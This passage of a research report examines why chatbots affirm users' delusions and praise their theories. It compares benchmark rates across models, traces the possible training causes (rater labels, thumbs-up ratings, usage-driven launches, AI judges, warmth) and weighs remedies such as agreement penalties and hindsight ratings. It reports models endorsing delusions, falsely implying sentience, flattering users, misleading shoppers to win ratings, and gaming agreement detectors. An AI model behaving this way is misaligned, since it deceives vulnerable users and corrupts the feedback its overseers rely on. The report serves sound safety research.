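The 1.4% includes everything these people write. If a company trained a reward model on a million ratings, and everyone rated equally often, about 14,000 would come from this group. Only about 100 would concern replies to messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania. The model could probably learn something about the group's general tastes from 14,000 ratings, but 100 is very few for learning a separate rule about delusions.

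Training could directly reward affirming an unusual belief even if few users express one. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in agreement on a prompt depends on the reward gap for that prompt, regardless of how often people send it. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to treat 2% of simulated users differently, though something in those users' descriptions always set them apart. That share is close to 1.4% but nearly 30 times 0.07%. A chatbot can also learn a general habit of validation from everyone else's ratings and return visits, without any data from this group.

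### What the logs of delusional spirals contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people belonged to a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. A language model labelled each message for behaviours such as claiming to be sentient, and its labels matched the human majority on 78% of test messages.

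Judging from the logs, users in severe cases could plausibly send 20 times the usual number of messages. Eleven of the logs have dates, and their median is about 57 messages a day. Users wrote a little over half of all messages, so this means roughly 30 a day from the user, or 20 times as many as someone who sends ten a week. The dated logs often cover a year or more, so some people probably wrote far more per day during their worst periods.

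But these participants are unlikely to be typical of OpenAI's 0.07%. In their logs, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. OpenAI's two figures imply a similar share, one message in seven, if the affected users write no more than average. So either most of the affected users aren't heavy users, or OpenAI counted fewer kinds of message. The second is quite possible, since OpenAI's figure covers signs of mental health emergencies, not every delusional remark.

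Both of this reference's example beliefs were common in the 19 logs. Nine contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had AI sentience as a main theme. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%.

GPT-4o wrote 81% of the messages for which the model is known. It was the default model in a very popular chatbot for much of the period, so it would account for most of the logged messages even if it were no worse than its rivals. Moore and colleagues also have no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm.

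They also looked at which messages came before long stretches of further conversation. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Giving the user's ideas grand significance also went with longer conversations.

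If these replies caused people to stay, a reward for continuing the conversation would teach a chatbot to claim feelings and praise users' theories, but the analysis can't show that they did. Long conversations contain more messages and leave more time for romance, so anything common in them will appear to predict length. Romantic messages from the user also predicted longer conversations, so the user's attachment may explain much of the pattern.

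A reward for affirming the user does not explain a few of the stories well. One man came to believe that he could see into the future after the chatbot gave him a faulty explanation of physics, so the chatbot had supplied part of the false belief. Another participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot, so playing along was at first what the user had asked for, but the participant ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

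### Whether affirmation comes early or late

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned logs from 18 participants into a test for other models. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, gave a new model the conversation up to each user message, and had GPT-5.1 judge the reply. They did not add the new model's replies to the conversation, so every model received the same history.

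The researchers then included more of the original conversation before each stretch. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, by about four percentage points, and the rate of affectionate or romantic expressions by about six. These estimates adjust for how often the original chatbot had already behaved in these ways. The rate of general sycophancy didn't measurably change.

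The model's training was the same however long the conversation ran, so a long history can lead it to affirm a belief without any new reward. Approval-based training may still have made the model more likely to follow the user's lead. A chatbot trained on user ratings might also affirm more as the conversation reveals what the user wants to hear. We therefore can't tell from late affirmation alone whether the model learned to please this user or tends to continue whatever story is under way.

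The written reasoning of another model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, offers limited evidence for the second possibility. The model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the narrative the user's love made it alive. A user who takes the conversation as fact wouldn't see that distinction. However, written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

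Chatbots can also affirm a doubtful claim in their first reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 chatbots on such claims with no earlier conversation. The models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Most of these claims were less extreme than delusions.

The difference fits the idea that chatbots learned from believers' ratings, because someone who is closed to disagreement will presumably rate agreement higher. It fits the idea that they learned from rater labels just as well, because in two of the three preference datasets, including the one labelled by crowdworkers, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

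### Which companies' models affirm delusions

Several teams have compared models using invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a test called psychosis-bench and concluded that every model it tried could reinforce delusions. Moore and colleagues report that Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, which uses simulated conversations and an AI judge, produced the same finding in 2025. Also in 2025, Tim Hua tested leading models over several turns with simulated users who had psychosis. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a study of five models by Nicholls and colleagues, found that a longer conversation history affected some models more than others.

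If every model reinforces delusions to some extent, no single company's methods can be the whole cause. The size of the differences between models is more informative. DelusionEval reports figures for models from five companies, and the table gives the rates of three of the behaviors it measures for a selection of those models.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents its sentience | Gives positive affirmation |
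|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 18.5% | 18.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 32.1% | 40.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 1.2% | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 82.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 58.0% |

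These rates are far higher than in everyday use, because the researchers picked stretches of conversation in which a chatbot had already shown the behaviour. The earlier replies also make a model more likely to continue it. Some models might never have reached that point by themselves.

GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI reportedly began training models on choices between two answers before it released GPT-4o, and this difference would be expected if that training rewarded affirmation. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so version HH, released in April 2025, can't be responsible. But GPT-4o differed from GPT-4 Turbo in many other ways, any of which could have contributed.

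Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o did. DelusionEval doesn't cover how companies trained their models, and both companies may use live ratings without saying so. If they don't, live ratings aren't necessary for high rates of affirmation. OLMo 3 is better evidence that sycophancy can develop without live ratings, but the tests on it didn't involve delusions.

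GPT-5.4 has by far the lowest endorsement rate of the models in the table. It came out three months after Altman told staff to make better use of user signals. If OpenAI did so, it evidently still achieved a very low rate on this test.

Deliberate safety training is the most likely explanation. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies to difficult mental health conversations met its standards, up from 27% for the version released in August. OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose hard cases on purpose. Even so, such a large change within two months makes comparisons between companies hard to interpret. A low rate of affirmation may mean that a company's feedback never rewarded it, or that the feedback did and the company later trained the behaviour away.

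Across the 18 model configurations in DelusionEval, those that praise and encourage people more also tend to endorse more delusions (the correlation is about 0.7). One would expect this if affirming people is a general habit that spreads. But several of the models are closely related, so the 18 configurations aren't independent observations.

There are also clear exceptions. GPT-5.4 gave positive affirmation slightly more often than Qwen3.5-397B but endorsed delusions one sixteenth as often. A model can therefore keep most of its encouragement while endorsing far fewer delusions.

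The replays may understate what happens in the real products. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again, they found delusional behaviour in 50% of its replies, compared with 86% in the original conversations, most of which came from some version of GPT-4o. They expected a drop because they had picked conversations that went badly. They add that the original chatbots may have had different system prompts or memories of earlier conversations, which the replay left out.

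### AI judges, user profiles and warmth

Many companies now have an AI model score replies against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether harmless-sounding criteria could make a model sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values that an automated process had drawn from real conversations with AI, and chose 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus then wrote rubrics for these values. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

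The team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, separately on each rubric and on another that favoured the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often. The largest gap, almost six points, was for supportiveness.

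Two points is a fairer measure of what a supportive rubric adds, because a model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%. The researchers had also picked values likely to produce the effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. But the gap was 1.66 points at step 500 and was still widening when training stopped, so a longer run might have produced a larger one.

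A short profile of the user had a bigger effect, without any training. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user immediately before his message, much as a chatbot with memory might receive one. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was, not just to the presence of a profile.

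The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. When that conversation was about unrelated science and mathematics, agreement was only 2.42 points above the level with no added context. Long personal conversations without a profile raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different invented user.

A chatbot that remembers the man with the encryption formula as a self-taught cryptographer on the verge of a breakthrough may therefore agree with him more readily in a new chat. The profiles in the experiment were synthetic and always relevant, whereas real memories can be patchy or wrong. A profile's effect also depends on how the model already behaves. The large difference between GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.6 Opus presumably comes from training, but the experiment doesn't show which part.

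Training for warmth is another candidate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* study that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites their work as evidence that such training increases validation of incorrect beliefs.

Feedback may also encourage affirmation indirectly, by making chatbots warmer. Meta's users gave more hearts to cheerful replies, and OpenAI's staff spent years making ChatGPT friendlier. If a company makes its chatbot warmer because users reward warmth, and the warmer chatbot accepts more false claims, then user ratings have encouraged affirmation even though nobody gave a thumbs-up to a reply that affirmed a delusion.

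Warmth doesn't always come with endorsement, though. In DelusionEval, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship towards the user about as often as GPT-4o (40.8% versus 42.1%) but endorsed delusions a third as often.

### How well each account holds up

In-product ratings have the most direct connection to unusual beliefs. They are the only deliberate judgements that come from the person who holds the belief, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their view of reality. Training on user choices also fits the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The main difficulty for this explanation is the comparison with Gemini and Grok. But those companies may also train on ratings, or their models may have learned to affirm such beliefs from other chatbots' replies. The second is possible, since OLMo 3 became more sycophantic by learning from a larger model's answers.

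This makes the account hard to refute, which is also a weakness. Supporting it would require evidence that chatbots affirm unusual beliefs less often when ratings are removed from training, and no company has published such a comparison. Meta's experiment with hearts also does not show whether training on ratings does more than make a chatbot cheerful.

Those who blame launch decisions can point out that choosing which model to release based on usage affects every trait of the model, whatever its training rewarded. This could explain how a company with written rules against sycophancy kept releasing sycophantic models. But while retention can favour a model that validates everyone, people with delusions are too rare for retention data to show how the model treats them. The explanation also assumes that validation brings ordinary users back, and the evidence for that is mostly what people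 say they would do.

*Lost in Delusion* treats sycophancy as the main link between chatbots and the reinforcement of delusions, and training on human preferences as the root cause, because it steers models towards agreement. The best argument for this explanation is that it applies across companies, since nearly all chatbots go through some form of preference training and all the models in these tests affirm delusions to some degree. Shapira and colleagues add a theoretical argument that optimisation can amplify a bias but doesn't create one, so the source must lie in the learned reward.

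But a learned reward can favour agreement that no rater preferred, and the starting model may already be sycophantic. If most companies use similar labels, the labels alone can't explain why one model endorses delusions in 1% of replies and another in 62%. Raters may account for a low level of affirmation across the industry, and other causes for how far each company's models exceed it.

Experiments that changed one thing at a time support the view that human feedback isn't the main cause. A rubric, a profile or a longer conversation each increased affirmation or inappropriate agreement, even though no human judged the replies. Open models also show much of their sycophancy before preference training starts. But the measured effects are modest. The supportive rubrics raised the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 13% compared with their opposites, and a matched profile raised them by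 roughly 45%. The odds that GPT-4o would endorse a delusion were about two and a half times those for GPT-4 Turbo. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that something with a larger effect changed between the two OpenAI models.

AI judges depend partly on human feedback. Developers usually train them on human preferences at some stage, and people decide which values go into a rubric.

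The most likely cause also depends on the belief. Paid raters may have directly rewarded agreement with a user who thinks his chatbot is conscious, but they had almost no chance to reward agreement with one user's private theory about encryption. A chatbot that endorses such a theory more likely learned to validate people in general, from any mix of rater labels, user ratings and engagement metrics, or learned to agree from similar users who rewarded it for doing so.

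## Which remedy acts on which channel

A company that wants its chatbot to stop endorsing home-made encryption theories usually can't tell which feedback caused the habit. If it came from user ratings and the company rewrites its raters' guidelines, the next version will probably flatter people about as much as the last. So for each remedy, it matters what would stay the same if the company were wrong about the cause.

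### Better labels from paid raters

The simplest change is to instruct raters to check the user's claim before they compare tone, and to prefer a kind correction to a warm endorsement. This seems most promising for claims that a chatbot is conscious, because raters do see those and have tended to pick the more agreeable reply. New instructions can't help with theories that raters never see. For those, the company would have to write conversations like the encryption theorist's, add them to the labelling queue and find a cryptographer to judge the replies.

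Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a more representative pool of raters. Their best evidence is that raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement, though its instructions and prompts also differed.

They also suggest reweighting the data according to whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to disagreement and what the claim is about. In the earlier example where nine in ten users were right, a reward model could predict 90% of the choices just by favouring agreement. If the company counts each comparison in which the user was mistaken nine times, that shortcut predicts only half of the weighted choices, so the model has to learn something about which claims are true to do better.

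Reweighting makes the data noisier, since 1,000 comparisons weighted this way carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. It also requires someone to decide which users are right. And it would do little for grandiose beliefs, because they hardly appear in HH-RLHF and reweighting doesn't add examples.

If user ratings are causing the approval-seeking, better rater labels can only counteract their effect. In the earlier example with equal weights on both rewards, the raters' gap would have to double from −1 to −2 just to keep agreement at its starting rate of 20%.

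### A penalty for agreeing with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward after a model has learned it. On prompts where the user is wrong, training would use

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y)

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)}

As before, A is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing and correcting replies. If M₀ is at least as large as M₁, λ is zero and training goes ahead as usual. Otherwise, the penalty is just large enough to bring agreement back to its starting rate.

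When all agreeing replies share one score and all corrections share another, the penalty equals the gap between them. In the earlier example with one rare, very high-scoring correction, λ is 0.83 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, λ is zero because that correction already outweighs everything else.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty yields the model closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree with the mistaken user no more often than the starting model did. The penalty lowers the weight of every agreeing reply by the same factor, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a muddled one.

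However, the penalty only stops this stage of training from increasing agreement. If the model already endorses false claims 20% of the time, it still will afterwards. In the mixing example, the penalty would bring agreement under the equal blend of rewards back down from 29.2% to 20%, whereas dropping user ratings would cut it to 8.4%.

Finding a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty, λ, that holds the average rate of agreement steady. That average can stay the same while agreement rises on some claims and falls on others. Suppose half of the false claims have a reward gap of +1 and the other half a gap of −1, with β = 1 and a starting rate of 20% for both. A shared penalty of about 0.3 keeps the average at 20%, but the chatbot then agrees with about 33% of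 the first half and 6% of the second. If the first half were private theories and the second half common misconceptions, the company would meet its target even though its chatbot endorsed more private theories than before.

The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a simple classifier applied to the chatbot's internal activity. They warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality and that training against a detector tends to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, the chatbot might stop telling the encryption theorist that he's right and instead ask which journal he has in mind, which implies agreement in a way the detector could miss.

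The paper that proposes the penalty doesn't test it, but cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet measured whether the minimal version of the penalty preserves more of training's other benefits than a cruder version.

The penalty would work on a reward learned from either rater labels or thumbs-up data, but it does not constrain launch decisions. A company could train eight candidates with the penalty and still release the most validating one because its users came back more often.

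### Rewards that developers can inspect

An ordinary reward model gives a single score, so a developer can't see whether it has learned to reward flattery. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward whose parts are visible. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution, a public document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these.

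Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of replies on these behaviours and ranked the replies using the constitution as a guide. The researchers found the weighted sum of behaviour scores that best predicted each model's rankings. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings. Its weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

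These rankings came from AI models, so they aren't evidence about human raters. They do show that a judge can be given the right principle and still reward the opposite, which is a reason not to rely on new guidelines alone.

Once developers can see how much weight a reward gives to sycophancy, they can change it. Gaebler and colleagues raised the penalty on sycophancy, used the new reward to choose the best of several replies to each prompt, and fine-tuned three models on the chosen replies. They then asked each model to rate a text out of five after the user said he liked it, and again after the user said he disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although the training used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

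The team also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights and desirable ones could not have negative weights. The data still determined the size of each weight, and the results were similar.

A separate experiment tested whether such a reward resists biased labels by adding gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the chatbots trained with them, but chatbots trained with the rubric changed little, even without sign constraints, because no rubric item could favour one gender.

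Agreement is harder to exclude this way because it accompanies many desirable traits. If supportive replies tend to endorse the user, a positive weight on supportiveness still rewards some endorsement. The rubric can also miss sycophancy because the grader compares a reply with fresh replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the chatbot praises the encryption formula no matter who presents it, the grader detects no sycophancy, even though the man still gets his endorsement.

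Gaebler and colleagues chose among fixed sets of replies and didn't test reinforcement learning, which might produce replies that get around the rubric. They also didn't fit the rubric to user ratings. Doing so could be useful because it would show a company, before it trains on its users' approval, how much of that approval is predicted by flattery.

### Safer ways to use ratings

A company can give user ratings a small weight in the reward, but a weight that is safe for the average user may not be safe for a believer. In the mixing example, a weight of one third left agreement unchanged. If the encryption theorist and people like him have a gap of +5 instead of +2, the same weight makes the combined gap +1 and raises agreement with them from 20% to 40.5%. The company would need to measure the gap on conversations like theirs, where ratings are scarce.

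Ratings can also serve as fault reports. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A reviewer, or a program that can check the answer, could investigate each thumbs-down and pass only confirmed errors on to training. If the theorist gives a correction a thumbs-down, the reviewer finds nothing wrong and the click has no effect. The drawbacks are that reviewers cost money and that strangers would be reading personal conversations.

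Meta uses predicted ratings only to rank candidate replies, and it caps win rates. Both measures limit how much one round of training can change the model, but neither removes the preference for flattery.

One possible precaution is to leave out conversations in which the user seems distressed. Williams and colleagues tested a similar filter, using GPT-4o-mini to reject harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, a harm score with a strict cut-off, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. No method was clearly best, and combining them helped less than the researchers had hoped.

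Harmful habits that the models learned in one setting often appeared in others. Removing every conversation about delusions might therefore achieve little if the chatbot still learns from conversations about quarrels and business plans that users like being told they're right. A filter for distress would also miss a cheerful user with a delusional theory about encryption, and it would discard complaints from distressed people whom the chatbot had failed.

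If a company changed how it uses ratings, any sycophancy from other sources would remain, as seems to have happened when OpenAI went back from the HH version of ChatGPT to the earlier GG version.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

A rating at the end of a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen next, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by raising those expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the judge simulated consequences before the judge gives a rating.

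In the main experiments, a shopping assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the assistant. One version of the assistant was trained on ratings given immediately, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer learned whether the product met its needs. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

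The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase scored −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement. If it met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored zero.

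The first row of the table shows that people rated the two assistants almost equally after the conversation, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found little difference between a misleading assistant and a much more honest one.

The training also had some effect outside shopping, but little on sycophancy. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

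Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulated outcome can remove a chatbot's incentive to mislead, provided the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer. But errors in the simulation can still reward the wrong answer. A simulator that can't assess cryptography might predict that a flawed formula will make its inventor famous, and the judge would then give full marks to a chatbot that endorsed it.

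A company could also ask real users again a few weeks later. This would help most when the outcome is clear by then, as with a purchase or a published test number, and least with a belief that no outcome is likely to settle, such as the belief that a chatbot is conscious.

### Launch decisions without a bonus for usage

If usage data shape the chatbot mainly through launch decisions, changing the reward won't be enough. The company could ignore usage when choosing a version, but it would miss faults that drive people away, such as slow or useless replies.

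As a compromise, a company can reject versions with low usage without favoring those with high usage. In the earlier example with eight candidates, launching the one with the best retention added 0.71 standard deviations of validation. If the company instead rejects the two candidates with the worst retention and chooses among the other six for unrelated reasons, the expected increase falls to 0.19.

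After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised another kind of veto, under which problems such as hallucination, deception and personality can block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These volunteers may be more like the people who complained about HH than like the average participant in an A/B test.

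A sycophancy test can catch the problem whichever channel caused it, which is especially useful when the cause is unknown. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 20% to 23%, a company would need roughly 3,000 test prompts per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same prompts. The company should also compare each version with a fixed standard, because if each launch may be two points worse than the last, four launches can add eight points without any of them failing the test.

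The test must also resemble the conversations that go wrong, since standard sycophancy tests missed the targeted harm in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A useful test would include long conversations and user profiles as well as single questions.

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent. In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that people it helps will want to subscribe long term. A subscription is better evidence of value than an extra ten minutes of chat, but a user who keeps enjoying the flattery, as the encryption theorist might, could also subscribe for years.

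### OpenAI's safeguards since August 2025

In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and promised that ChatGPT would help users think through big personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, rather than give a verdict. It also said it had worked with more than 90 physicians to write criteria for judging long conversations, and was forming an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction.

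In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o did, and listed safeguards in long conversations as something to strengthen. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had taught the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to professional care. ChatGPT also began passing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and offering more crisis hotlines. The Decoder reports that more than 170 experts took part and that, by OpenAI's count, rule-breaking replies fell by 65–80%, depending on the topic.

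With that update, OpenAI added two test sets, one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one for signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. It built both around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The second set is closer to the encryption theorist's case than a general sycophancy test is, because a person can have an isolated delusion without being in obvious crisis.

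A later feature, safety summaries, helps ChatGPT recognise danger that only becomes clear over time. OpenAI currently uses it only for self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't cover a false theory that involves neither.

There is little independent evidence on any of this. The review of GPT-5 by Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists predates the October update. GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed delusions in DelusionEval, which is more encouraging, but an OpenAI model did the judging. Replayed conversations also can't show whether break reminders, hotlines or rerouting help anyone.

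These safeguards mostly act on the chatbot's replies or on what happens around them, so they are useful whatever causes the approval-seeking, but they don't change what users reward. If a later version gives more weight to user ratings, training could undo some of the restraint the safeguards added. Outsiders can't judge that risk without knowing how OpenAI now uses feedback.

### What the attorneys general asked for

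US Attorneys General (2025) sent a letter to 13 companies demanding changes to deal with what they called sycophantic and delusional outputs. The recipients included OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and the companion-app makers Chai, Replika and Character Technologies. The coalition had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

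The letter's signatories write that reinforcement learning from human feedback is known to favour answers that match users' beliefs, and that giving it too much influence, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, can make a chatbot sycophantic. They cite both Anthropic's 2023 study of raters and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, so they treat rater labels and user ratings as one problem.

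Their 16 demands mostly concern other things.

| What the demands act on | What the companies should do |
|---|---|
| Rater labels | Train everyone who provides feedback for reinforcement learning in the company's policy on these outputs |
| Launch decisions and staff incentives | Keep revenue out of decisions about safety; name responsible executives; tie performance measures to safety as well as growth |
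| Testing and release | Test models first and publish the results; allow outside audits and evaluations; recall products that can't be made safe |
| Disclosure | Report datasets that could lead to bias or sycophancy; log incidents and any resulting changes to training |
| The chatbot's behaviour | Adopt policies against manipulative design; block unlawful replies to children; adapt conversations to the user's age |
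| Warnings and complaints | Show a permanent warning; notify users who saw harmful outputs; protect staff who raise concerns |
| Crisis response | Publish rules on when to alert professionals, police or parents |

Only the first row directly concerns the people who supply training feedback, and it can only work for paid raters, since no company can train hundreds of millions of users. None of the demands limits the use of thumbs data or engagement metrics as a reward. The demand to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" comes closest to addressing launch decisions based on usage, but a company could comply and still measure usefulness by whether users return daily, as OpenAI does.

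Warnings don't change how a chatbot is trained, and the chatbot's replies can undermine them. One reply quoted in the letter assures a user that "crazy people" don't ask whether they are crazy. A man who trusts the chatbot more than his family may pay little attention to a warning under the message box.

The demand to notify users could also be unworkable. The letter defines a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead, including replies in which the chatbot seems human. That covers ordinary factual mistakes, so users would get frequent notices and soon learn to ignore them.

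The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 and warned that companies might already be breaking state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They also cited a Maryland law against encouraging children to act against their own interests and a Vermont law that gives online businesses a duty of care towards children. As they describe them, neither law regulates which signals a company may train on.

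### What the remedies cost

Dropping user ratings would discard many reports of real errors, including some that no paid rater could spot. Penalising agreement could produce a chatbot that argues with people who are right. Suppose 90% of users' claims are true and the fact-checking model used to assign penalties misjudges 5% of claims in each direction. Out of 1,000 claims, it would correctly flag 95 false ones and wrongly flag 45 true ones. Nearly a third of the penalties would fall on justified agreement, and these errors would probably affect people with true but surprising claims more often than others.

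Users may also object, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A company that loses users to a more flattering rival will be tempted to undo the remedy. But some corrections seem to reduce approval very little. The honest shopping assistant scored only 0.05 points lower than the misleading one immediately after the conversation, and OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies with and without safety summaries. Neither result involved telling someone that his life's work was mistaken, which would draw the strongest objections.

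Gaebler and colleagues found that their models' general knowledge and ability to follow instructions stayed broadly stable as they changed the reward, though some models scored below their untrained versions. They didn't measure warmth. A company could test for it by asking users to compare two equally accurate corrections, one friendly and one blunt, and rewarding only the difference in tone.

The table sets the remedies against the possible causes of a chatbot's habit of affirming unusual beliefs.

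| Remedy | Rater labels | Ratings used as a reward | Launches chosen by usage | AI judges, user profiles or long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, broader rater pools, reweighted labels | Reduce the bias on claims that raters see | Can only push against it | No effect | Little effect, unless AI judges learn from the labels |
| Agreement penalty | Stops training from adding agreement | Same | No effect | Works on an AI judge's reward; keeps the starting rate |
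| Rubric with constrained signs | Blocks a direct reward for sycophancy | Same, if fitted to ratings | No effect | Blocks it for AI judges; little effect on profiles |
| Lower weight on ratings, or use only as fault reports | No effect | Reduces or removes the reward | No effect | No effect |
| Leaving out distressed users' conversations | No effect | Removes some examples; the habit may spread from others | No effect | No effect |
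| Ratings after the outcome | Helps if raters see outcomes | Helps when reality gives a clear answer | Helps if launches use the later ratings | Helps if AI judges see outcomes |
| Usage as a veto only | No effect | No effect | Greatly weakens the selection | No effect |
| Sycophancy test that can block a launch | Catches what the test covers | Same | Same | Same, if the test includes profiles and long conversations |
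| Distress training, rerouting and hotlines | Limit harm; the labels stay the same | Limit harm; the reward stays the same | Limit harm; the selection continues | Limit harm, less reliably in long conversations |
| On-screen warnings | No effect on training | No effect on training | No effect on selection | No effect on the model |
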